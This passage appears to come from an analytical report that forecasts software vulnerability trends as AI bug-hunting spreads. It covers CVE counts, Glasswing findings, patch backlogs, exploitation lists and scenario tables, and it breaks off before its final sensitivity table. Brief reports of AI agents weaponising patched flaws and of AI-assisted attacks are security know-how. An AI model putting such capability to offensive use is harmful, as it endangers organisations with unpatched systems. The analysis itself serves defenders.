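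Claude's severity ratings need a similar discount. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In the May figures, outside reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of Claude's high and critical ratings.

### Who gets credit for a CVE

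By 9 November, VulnCheck could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 up to then. VulnCheck researcher Josh Bressers says that AI drives a majority of the rise in CVEs. The two claims are compatible because the 442 include only CVEs credited to one company, while Bressers is talking about the cause of the whole increase.

At 2025's pace, there would have been about 41,000 CVEs by 9 November, so the rise was roughly 52,000. For Bressers to be right, AI has to account for more than 26,000 of those additional CVEs, about 60 times the number VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic.

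Software makers that use AI on their own products could account for a large part of the rise in disclosed vulnerabilities. Microsoft's September and October releases alone contained nearly 2,200 more vulnerabilities than usual, five times Anthropic's 442. The study that compared Glasswing firms mainly with Chinese ones estimated 36 extra disclosures per firm per month. At that rate, the roughly 50 original partners would add 12,600 disclosures over seven months, about a quarter of the rise. The real number is probably lower, because some partners, such as the bank JPMorgan Chase, sell little software.

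Independent researchers also use these models without Anthropic appearing in the credits. Naveen Sunkavally found a vulnerability in Apache's ActiveMQ with Claude's help and estimated that Claude had done 80% of the work. VulnCheck's tally doesn't appear to include it. Garrity notes that no single reporter accounts for more than about 3% of the reports at GitHub, and no project for more than about 7%. That pattern is more consistent with a tool that thousands of people can use than with one company's campaign.

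Bressers's claim is still an inference from timing and from who published the CVEs. Some of the rise has other causes. If the whole increase at GitHub and VulnCheck from January to April came from fuller cataloguing, that would explain about 4,300 CVEs, or 8% of the rise. The wider interest in bug-hunting that Epoch AI noted may account for more, though news about AI probably created much of that interest. On these numbers, AI bug-hunting could plausibly account for most of the rise, but the CVE credits can't confirm it.

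### Estimating the total from two searches

The overlap between two independent searches gives an estimate of the total, as in the earlier example of two teams. Ecologists count animals this way and call the method capture-recapture. If one search finds *n* = 200 flaws, another finds *m* = 150, and *k* = 30 are in both sets, then

total ≈ nm/k = 200 × 150/30 = 1,000

Together the searches found 320 different flaws, which leaves about 680 hidden. The estimate is sensitive to chance. With 1,000 flaws, the overlap would usually fall between about 21 and 39, which would give estimated totals of 1,430 and 770 respectively.

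Shared blind spots cause a larger error that more data won't reduce. Suppose neither tool can detect 600 of the 1,000 flaws. The first tool finds half of the other 400 and the second finds three-eighths of them, which again makes 200 and 150. The expected overlap is now 75, so the formula gives a total of 400, which includes only the flaws these tools can detect. The estimate is also too low when some flaws are harder, but not impossible, for both tools to find. Two AI models with similar training are likely to share such weaknesses.

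The estimate will instead be far too high if two teams divide the code between them, because they'll hardly ever find the same flaw. The method fails completely if the developer fixes the first set of flaws before the second search begins, because the overlap is then zero.

Mozilla fixes the flaws that searchers find, so the two Firefox searches can't serve as a capture-recapture test. When flaws are repaired between searches, an analyst can instead estimate the total from the drop in finds. If a search finds 200 flaws and an identical search after the repairs finds 150, the first search removed a quarter of the flaws, so the total was 800. In Firefox, finds rose from 22 to 271, so this calculation gives no sensible answer. The second search was not identical to the first, and it mainly shows how little the first had revealed about the total.

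### How often two parties find the same flaw

The dispute between Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier over whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense is partly about how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If flaws are sparse, a defender who repairs one has a good chance of removing one that an attacker also knows, whereas if they are dense, the attacker probably has a different one.

Older studies disagree on the size of the overlap. The RAND study of zero-days estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of a private collection of vulnerabilities within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined repeated reports of the same flaw in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had a second finder within a year. RAND's collection held flaws that their owners had kept secret, perhaps because they were hard to find,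 while many people look for browser flaws in the same places.

Either figure can serve as a rough discovery rate. If outsiders find 5.7% of a typical set of hidden flaws in a year, the full set is nearly 18 times the number they find. At 15% to 20%, the multiple is five to seven. Both estimates are probably too low because searchers tend to look for similar flaws.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that AI has increased rediscovery but gives no rate. The ledger's duplicates don't measure this overlap, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, although VulnCheck treats duplicates as a sign that other people had found the bugs first. Garrity found a better clue in September: maintainers had patched 18 findings before Anthropic reported them. The ledger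 then listed 202 findings as fixed, so if the 18 are among them, somebody else had fixed about 9% first. Some of those fixes may have been accidental, for instance if a programmer rewrote the code for another reason.

More rediscovery could mean that each search now finds a larger share of all flaws, so fewer remain, or that AI models search alike and keep finding the same flaws. Flaws found by other methods could help distinguish between these explanations. If one model found 60% of another model's flaws but only 15% of those that human experts found independently in the same code, the models would have much in common and many flaws would remain. If it found about 60% of both sets, the better explanation would be that fewer flaws remain. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has seen different AI models keep finding different bugs in the same code, which suggests that they don't all miss exactly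 the same flaws.

### Whether the surge will fade

Dontje forecasts that the surge will level off and then decline, reasoning that old code is finite and that AI mostly finds known kinds of flaws in it. Talos also points to earlier spikes that faded, such as the one in format-string flaws, which peaked in 2005. These flaws occur when a program treats a user's text as formatting instructions.

For a single program, the first premise seems right, and curl may already be an example. Across all programs, though, the number of discoveries depends on how much unsearched code is left. By May, Anthropic had scanned somewhat more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the number of projects that had received reports more than doubled by November. Companies are also starting at different times, so short surges at one after another can add up to a long surge in the total. In November, Atlassian fixed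 318 vulnerabilities in a single bulletin and Chrome fixed 204, according to CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*.

Discoveries can fall only so far after the peak, because new code brings new flaws. In the earlier model of a growing code base, the discovery rate eventually returns to the rate at which programmers introduce flaws, and AI-written code may have raised that rate. Discoveries could therefore decline from the peak and still remain permanently above their pre-2026 level.

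The premise that AI finds known kinds of flaws is accurate so far, but it doesn't make a lasting decline more likely. About two-thirds of the public CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors. Only two are in its category for broken authorization, which would cover the online shop's missing ownership check. This is partly because many of the scanned projects are in C, where memory errors are common. But if current models are also worse at finding authorization flaws, a later model could find many more flaws in code where today's models appear to have run out of them.

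The share of vulnerabilities that models found on the CyberGym test rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But the test can contain only flaws that somebody already knew about, so a model that found all of them could still miss kinds that nobody has looked for.

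Clearing out old code was only part of the reason format-string flaws declined. Compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs, also began to warn about these mistakes, so programmers wrote fewer of them. Memory-safety flaws have been well known for even longer, yet they remained a majority of serious vulnerabilities for decades because programmers kept adding them in C and C++. This history therefore supports predicting a lasting decline only if AI checks catch new flaws before release, which is also a condition in Dontje's forecast.

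Flawed patches are a smaller obstacle. If a share *q* of repairs each introduce one new flaw, clearing 1,000 flaws takes 1,000/(1 − *q*) repairs in total. That is 1,053 repairs at 5% and 1,250 at 20%. Surikov's AI repairs produced new types of scanner findings at close to the 20% rate. Bad patches therefore add a limited amount of work, although attackers may spot a new flaw in a patch more easily than one in old code.

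Depletion is a reasonable forecast for a product that people have searched repeatedly with the same kind of tool. It is much less reliable as a forecast for the worldwide total in 2027, which also depends on new models and how fast searchers move to code they haven't searched.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Reported flaws stay in the code until someone fixes them. In Anthropic's open-source campaign, the number of reported findings without a known patch grew from about 1,500 in May to nearly 4,500 in November. Anthropic reported 3,491 more findings in that time and learned of 532 more patches, or between six and seven reports per patch. At about 100 patches a month, clearing the existing backlog would take almost four years, even with no new reports.

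VulnCheck's figures look worse, with only 217 findings fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied. Even 629 may be too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The backlog also contains reports that aren't vulnerabilities, because 3,225 of the 5,087 were sent without an independent check.

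Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but most reports are waiting for someone to start on them. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because of what it called an "avalanche" of submissions.

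More findings have yet to reach the maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of them through that route. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says it is also holding back many real bugs for lack of capacity.

Organisations that repair their own code have done better. Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox flaws, and companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Checking findings before reporting them may also help. Cornelißen's project, KIberschutz, does this for every finding, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. The project covers only 15 software projects, so it is unclear whether the approach would work for thousands of reports.

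Some companies also detect more vulnerabilities than they can fix. In a July survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders, 37% called this the biggest barrier to securing the software they rely on, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Only 11% planned to invest next in more detection. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $35 million in Claude credits set aside to help secure open-source software. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to check and release them. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

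The backlog will also affect the CVE count in 2027. For flaws it reports from 1 January, Anthropic will shorten the usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. It also plans to start publishing severe findings that have already passed the old deadline. Both changes could bring forward CVEs from later in the year, and a forecaster who looked only at monthly totals could mistake this for faster discovery.

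## Records of exploitation and attackers' use of AI

The number of CVEs published each month quadrupled between January and November 2026. The lists of exploited vulnerabilities have grown much less, though the amount varies by list. If attackers exploited a fixed share of new vulnerabilities, the number they exploit would have quadrupled too.

### How many vulnerabilities attackers used

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of CVEs grew by 45%. VulnCheck (2026) counted 884 for all of 2025, which implies about 434 in the first half of that year and an increase of 14% over a year.

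*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's analysts recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6.

*The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that additions to CISA's list rose by 37% from the first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, while CVEs rose by 105%. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines CISA's and VulnCheck's lists with several others, shows 674 new listings in the first eight months of 2026 and 852 in all of 2025.

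| List | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Number | Change from 2025, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | Vulnerabilities of any age | 495 | +14% |
| Google | January to August | Only those disclosed and exploited within the period | 141 | +67% |
| Several lists combined | January to August | Vulnerabilities of any age, by date of first listing | 674 | +19% |
| CISA | January to September | Vulnerabilities of any age that have a clear remedy | | +37% |

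The VulnCheck and CISA percentages compare the same months of each year, and the other two compare with the average month of 2025.

The age of the vulnerabilities explains much of the gap between Google's 127 and VulnCheck's 884 for 2025. Greig notes that Google's count covers vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited within the period. Only 47.7% of VulnCheck's 884, or about 422, had 2025 identifiers. That is still more than three times Google's figure, probably because the two counts draw on different sources of evidence. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were each the first to report at least one exploited vulnerability on VulnCheck's list. Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, was first for 70 vulnerabilities, and a third of the list concerned WordPress and other systems for managing websites.

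Other lists for the same six months are much shorter. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited vulnerabilities and puts CISA's figure at 82. VulnCheck's own decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities on its list, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

Exploitation rates depend even more on definitions. Google found that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's rate is 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. But VulnCheck counts all vulnerabilities newly exploited in a period, including those disclosed earlier, and divides by the number of CVEs published in that period, so its rate isn't the share of those CVEs that attackers exploited. The rate also falls when CNAs assign identifiers to a larger number of minor flaws.

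Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other for this reason, and says that wider CVE numbering increased the number of CVEs but not of exploited vulnerabilities on the lists. Garrity's data suggest that it increased both. He links much of the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to firms such as Patchstack, which began assigning many more CVEs to WordPress plugins. Zero Day Clock's figures fit his explanation. New listings for web publishing software rose from 6.1 a month in 2021 to 25.8 in 2026, while those for operating systems rose only from 6.9 to 7.3.

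Exploited vulnerabilities have therefore increased along with disclosures, but far from proportionally, and the surge in disclosures may not have caused all of the increase. CISA's list had already grown by 30% in 2025, so growth of 37% is only a little faster than before.

The number of exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates High Risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting these from Google's totals leaves 99 and 66 other exploited vulnerabilities, or 8.25 a month in both periods. All the growth in the monthly rate was therefore in the High Risk group, although analysts may rate a vulnerability higher once they know that attackers are using it.

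### Whether urgent vulnerabilities stayed flat

In June, FIRST's forecasting team argued that disclosures were rising without a similar rise in exploitation. According to APNIC's summary, the number of vulnerabilities in CISA's list, or with an EPSS score above 10%, had stayed largely flat.

The published data behind this claim covered only CVEs issued by GitHub and VulnCheck up to the end of April. Gamblin called a CVE "actionable" if it met either condition. For May to December, he forecast 47 actionable CVEs among 7,773 from GitHub (0.6%) and 22 among 3,027 from VulnCheck (0.7%). This is good evidence that the wider cataloguing of early 2026 added little danger, but much weaker evidence about the later surge at large software makers.

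The claim still looked reasonable at the end of June, when additions to CISA's list were up 13% on the year before and CVEs were up 49%, according to Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026). By the end of September, additions were up 37%. If CISA's additions in 2025 were spread evenly over the first nine months, third-quarter additions were about 85% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Even if they weren't, the list clearly grew faster over the summer.

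The CISA half of FIRST's claim has therefore proved wrong about the numbers. The closest later evidence on the EPSS half is Google's risk rating, though it measures how much damage an attack could do and how reliably it would work, while EPSS estimates the probability of an attack. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that High Risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. That is a slightly faster rise than for all CVEs, so the increase was not limited to minor vulnerabilities.

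FIRST's broader argument, that the CVE count exaggerates the increase in danger, has held up better. CISA added about a third fewer vulnerabilities per published CVE in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. But part of the fall may be temporary, because exploitation often comes long after publication. Of the 884 vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's 2025 list, 320 had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack. Most CVEs from the second half of 2026 have been public for only a few months, so the number known to be exploited will rise.

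### Whether attackers prefer AI-found vulnerabilities

Garrity combined two datasets of vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. He compared this with VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4% and concluded that the data do not suggest AI-found vulnerabilities are more likely to be exploited.

The two percentages measure different things, however. The 1.3% is the exploited share of one group of vulnerabilities, while the 1.4% includes attacks on vulnerabilities that were years old. A fairer comparison would use the share of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 that attackers had exploited by the end of June. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, which is 0.6%. Including every vulnerability on VulnCheck's list that they exploited within a year of publication raises the share to 1.0%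 at most.

On this comparison, attackers exploited AI-found vulnerabilities somewhat more often than others. With only 14 cases, chance could easily explain a difference between 1.3% and 1.0%, but is unlikely to explain one between 1.3% and 0.6%. Attackers also had less time to exploit the AI-found vulnerabilities, since the largest AI bug-hunting programmes started only in April and May, as CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes.

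Google's data give a possible reason for a higher rate. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google believes were probably found with AI let an attacker run code on someone else's system, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI tools at important software. If so, the higher rate comes from the choice of targets, and it should fall as people scan more ordinary code.

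### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

The median time between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows where the change came from. The table halves the 2025 figures so that both columns cover six months:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025, average half-year | First half of 2026 |
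|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days after | 114 | 156 |
| 1 to 2 years after | 46 | 56 |
| More than 2 years after | 114 | 92 |

The largest proportional increase was in attacks that began between one day and one month after publication. But there were about 46% more new CVEs than in an average half of 2025, so this count would have risen from 40 to about 58 even if attackers had worked no faster. Random variation would typically move a count of 58 by seven or eight. The actual count of 75 is therefore some, but not strong, evidence of faster attacks.

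Google also found that n-days grew faster than zero-days. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Subtracting zero-days from the totals leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. An AI research agent discovered a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that one group of attackers exploited within four days of disclosure and five more groups exploited within a week.

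The security firm Rapid7 reports much shorter times from disclosure to exploitation than VulnCheck. For the third quarter of 2026, its average was three days, and 71% of exploitation started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7 tracked only 43 vulnerabilities, all of high or critical severity, and attackers could exploit 34 of them without logging in or tricking a user. VulnCheck's median of 80 days covers all kinds of software and includes vulnerabilities disclosed years earlier.

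Short delays between disclosure and first exploitation are easier to observe in recent data. If a vulnerability is disclosed in September and attackers first exploit it in December, a report on the third quarter can't include that three-month delay. To tell whether attackers are getting faster, analysts should therefore track each quarter's vulnerabilities for the same length of time.

The lists can't include zero-days that attackers are still using secretly. The average life of 6.9 years in the RAND study suggests that many stay secret for a long time. If AI is already helping attackers find zero-days, the lists will show it only after somebody notices the attacks. Some zero-days may never be listed, because defenders using AI can find the same vulnerability and the software's maker can fix it without anyone learning that attackers had used it.

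### How AI can increase attacks without adding flaws

The number of attacks can change even when the number of vulnerabilities does not. A simple expression for the expected attacks on one disclosed vulnerability is

expected attacks = N × w × c × (P − W)

*N* is the number of exposed systems that attackers consider worth attacking, and *w* is the chance that somebody turns the vulnerability into a working attack. *P* is the number of days after disclosure until users install the patch, and *W* is the number of days after disclosure until the attack works. *c* is the number of attacks per exposed system per day during the gap between *W* and *P*, which is zero if users patch before the attack works.

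Suppose users take 30 days to install a patch and attackers take 20 days to weaponise the vulnerability. Each system is then exposed for 10 days. If AI helps attackers finish in 2 days, the exposure rises to 28 days. The expected number of attacks becomes 2.8 times as high, although the software's vulnerability density has not changed. To bring the exposure back to 10 days, users would have to patch within 12 days.

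A published patch shows which code the maker changed, and AI can shorten *W* by helping attackers work out what was wrong with that code, which used to take skilled labour. Cheaper labour can also raise *w*, since attackers can work on vulnerabilities they would previously have ignored. *N* grows if small organisations become worth attacking. If *w* and *N* each double in the example, expected attacks rise by a factor of 11.2, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities only doubles. The lists in this section would show only the doubling, because they count each vulnerability once however many systems attackers break into.

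The example exaggerates the effect of speed, because users don't all patch on the same day. The median time to patch was 43 days in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. If half of the remaining unpatched systems receive the patch every 43 days, cutting *W* from 20 days to 2 raises the average exposure from about 45 days to 60, an increase of only a third. Organisations that patch slowly were already exposed for most of the time before they patched, so faster weaponisation makes the biggest difference to those that patch fairly promptly.

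Attackers can also gain only a limited amount from speed, because once weaponisation takes two days, reducing it to zero adds only two more days of exposure. Any large increase in exploitation after that would have to come from more targets, more attacks on each target or a larger share of vulnerabilities that attackers weaponise.

### Evidence that attackers use AI

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation, which was already down to days. The 2026 data are consistent with that prediction but don't show that AI was the cause. Google's analysts wrote only that it was "possible" that attackers were using language models to analyse patches and weaponise n-days faster. Attackers can do that analysis on their own computers without leaving any trace on the victim's system, so investigators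 usually have to infer the use of AI from speed or style.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant found an AI agent that exploited patched vulnerabilities without human input. In Rapid7's third-quarter data, 8% of the threat reports described AI playing an operational part. People still chose the targets and objectives in the documented cases, while AI helped with tactics and execution. The 8% is a share of published reports, not of attacks, and the data mostly predate the increase that British officials describe.

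On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining freely available tools, built for testing an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said this made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attacks are also "noisy" and easy to detect, so they may be overrepresented in what defenders see, compared with quieter uses of AI.

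The NCSC called Artex the most prominent of the attack tools. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, and it was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, according to Martin.

Only three weeks before its November warning, the NCSC had forecast an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had yet to see exploitation grow in line with disclosures (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because attackers who use AI to find forgotten passwords and unpatched systems can break into many more organisations without exploiting any additional vulnerabilities. Neither agency has published a count of AI-assisted attacks, so a forecaster can use the warnings to judge the direction of change but not its size.

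### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can search for vulnerabilities first, because software makers can scan their own code before release and several AI developers have given defenders early access to their strongest models. Garrity argues that such access is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find vulnerabilities before its makers do. His count of early exploitation supports this so far. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, close to the 194 and 196 in his comparison figures for 2025 and 2024, even though CNAs published many more CVEs.

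The argument that AI helps attackers more than defenders is mostly about what happens after a vulnerability is discovered. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He considers autonomous defensive systems too immature to rely on. An attacker whose AI agent fails can try again, but a hospital whose agent installs a bad patch may lose the use of its systems. Defenders also have to deal with every serious vulnerability, because an attacker needs only one that works.

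Patching records support Chismon's position. In Verizon's data, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. Exploitation was the first step in 31% of breaches, a share 55% higher than the year before. Maintainers' limited capacity to write patches delays fixes further.

The disagreement depends largely on how well attackers can find vulnerabilities by themselves. Suppose a vulnerability would stay hidden from defenders for four years, and attackers have a 2% chance per year of secretly finding it. On average, they could exploit it for about 57 days, counting the cases where they never find it. If a defender finds and publishes it instead, and attackers take two days to weaponise it, a user who patches after 30 days is exposed for 28 days. Publication helps this user, but it harms anyone who takes longer than about two months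 to patch.

If AI raises the attackers' chance to 10% a year, the average secret exposure grows to about 257 days, and publication is better for everyone who patches within that time. The calculation overstates the harm from secrecy because it assumes that attackers would use a secret vulnerability as widely as a public one, when they often save zero-days for a few valuable targets. But it shows why better AI for attackers strengthens the argument for defenders to search as well.

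Attackers' abilities are improving quickly. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Following this advice reduces *N* and *P* in the expression above, and organisations can change both without knowing how many vulnerabilities their software contains.

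## Combining the evidence into a forecast and ranking the assumptions

The forecast below covers 2027 to 2031 and combines rough ranges from the evidence for how much code AI writes, how safe that code is, how fast searchers find flaws and how many flaws attackers use. Several of its inputs are guesses, so it is an illustration, more useful for comparing the inputs than for its totals.

AI multiplies the number of new flaws per year by the earlier factor *m*(1 − *s* + *sr*), which combines code volume (*m*), the AI-written share (*s*) and the density ratio (*r*). With *m* = 2, *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.5, programmers add 2.5 times as many flaws as they would without AI. Keeping *s* at 0.5 and varying *m* from 1.3 to 2 and *r* from 0.5 to 2 gives multipliers from about 1.0 to 3.0.

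### The inputs

Nobody has measured how many flaws are hidden in the world's software, so the starting stock has to be estimated from the CVE record. Epoch AI counts 47,801 CVEs for 2025. At a discovery rate of 0.13 a year, the lower of the two historical estimates from the ages of flaws, that implies a stock of about 368,000. Adding roughly 100,000 flaws written in 2026 and subtracting that year's expected 124,000 disclosures leaves about 350,000. The 0.13 estimate assumed that the yearly inflow of flaws was growing by 12%. For the stock to grow at the same rate while 13% of it was discovered each year, programmers must have been adding about 25% of it annually, or roughly 90,000 flaws.

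These figures cover only flaws that would get a CVE if somebody found them, so they leave out most private software.

| Input | Central value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws hidden at the start of 2027 | 350,000 | 175,000 to 700,000 | Calculated above; range assumed |
| New flaws per year without AI | 90,000 | 60,000 to 135,000 | Calculated above; range assumed |
| Code volume, *m* | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2 | Studies of releases and of one company's output |
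| AI-written share, *s* | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Studies of repositories |
| Density ratio, *r* | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | Controlled tests, with a lower minimum |
| Pace of searching | As in November 2026 | Half to double | CVE counts; range assumed |
| CVEs per flaw found, compared with November | 1 | 0.67 to 1.5 | Assumed |
| Share of found flaws still unrepaired in 2031 | 20% | 5% to 50% | Assumed |
| Response of exploitation to disclosures | 0.4 | 0 to 0.9 | Calculated below |
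| Attackers' capacity, compared with early 2026 | 1 | 1 to 3 | Assumed |

The minimum for *r* is below the 0.7 suggested for current models because models may write safer code by 2031. At the high end, *VibeGuard* cites an analysis by the vendor CodeRabbit in which AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human code, though most of those issues were probably not vulnerabilities.

November's 17,223 CVEs correspond to about 207,000 a year, so with 350,000 hidden flaws the discovery rate *b* is about 0.6. The slow and fast discovery cases use half and double that rate. Even the slow rate is more than twice the historical 0.13.

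To calculate density, the forecast also assumes 3.5 billion lines of code at the start and 420 million new lines a year without AI. The starting size makes the initial latent density 0.1 per thousand lines. A different starting size would change every density in proportion but would not affect the trends.

The last two inputs are the exponent relating exploitation to disclosures and the starting number of exploited vulnerabilities. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, VulnCheck's count of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by 14% while CVEs rose by 48%, which fits an exponent of 0.33. CISA's list gives 0.44 and Google's nearly 0.9. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which studied Glasswing firms, supports an exponent of zero, because the firms disclosed more flaws but the number exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4%.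 With the central value of 0.4, doubling disclosures raises the number of exploited flaws by 32%. The starting number is VulnCheck's 495 for the first half of 2026, or 990 a year.

### Six scenarios

The scenarios come from the earlier stock-and-flow model. "Safer" means *r* = 0.5, "equal" means *r* = 1 and "worse" means *r* = 2. With *m* and *s* at their central values, programmers add 108,000, 144,000 or 216,000 flaws a year. The first table gives latent density per thousand lines at the end of each year:

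| AI-written code | Discovery | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | Slow | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Equal | Slow | 0.092 | 0.084 | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| Worse | Slow | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Safer | Fast | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Equal | Fast | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Worse | Fast | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

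Density ends below 0.1 in all six scenarios, partly because the amount of code nearly doubles. Lower density is not always an improvement, because with worse code and slow discovery, density falls by 7% while the number of hidden flaws rises by 82%, to 637,000.

Yearly disclosures, in thousands, follow a different pattern:

| AI-written code | Discovery | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
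| Safer | Slow | 105 | 106 | 107 | 107 | 107 |
| Equal | Slow | 110 | 119 | 126 | 130 | 134 |
| Worse | Slow | 120 | 145 | 163 | 177 | 187 |
| Safer | Fast | 290 | 163 | 124 | 113 | 109 |
| Equal | Fast | 305 | 192 | 159 | 148 | 145 |
| Worse | Fast | 335 | 252 | 227 | 219 | 217 |

In 2027, moving from slow to fast discovery nearly triples the count, while the safety of AI-written code changes it by only about 15%. By 2031, the safety of AI-written code matters more than the speed of discovery. If that code is safe, fast and slow discovery give almost the same count, because searchers have already found the old flaws.

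Newly exploited flaws vary much less, since the forecast assumes that they respond weakly to disclosures:

| AI-written code | Discovery | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | Slow | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Equal | Slow | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Worse | Slow | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Safer | Fast | 1,700 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
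| Equal | Fast | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Worse | Fast | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

This table is the least reliable of the three. It is based on the assumptions that attackers' capacity stays constant for five years, which is unlikely, and that every disclosure helps attackers slightly. The Glasswing study found that the chance of a firm's flaw being a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms, probably because defenders found flaws before attackers did. If that holds more widely, fast discovery could lower exploitation instead of raising it.

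### Measuring how much each input matters

A sensitivity analysis moves one input from the bottom of its range to the top, keeps the others at their central values and measures how much the result changes. For example, raising *r* from 0.5 to 2 increases disclosures in 2031 from 115,000 to 216,000, a factor of 1.88. The natural logarithm of 1.88 is 0.63, which squares to 0.40. The squares for all the inputs add up to 1.76, so *r* accounts for 22% of the uncertainty.

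Logarithms suit this model because most of its inputs multiply one another, and because a halving and a doubling are equally large changes on a log scale. Squaring is appropriate because the variances of independent uncertainties add, and variances are squared quantities.

One pair of inputs can't vary separately. The CVE record fixes November's pace of discovery, so if more flaws are hidden, searchers must be finding a smaller proportion of them. The calculation therefore lowers *b* whenever it raises the starting stock. The table gives each input's share of the uncertainty in percent, and rounding means that some columns add up to 99:

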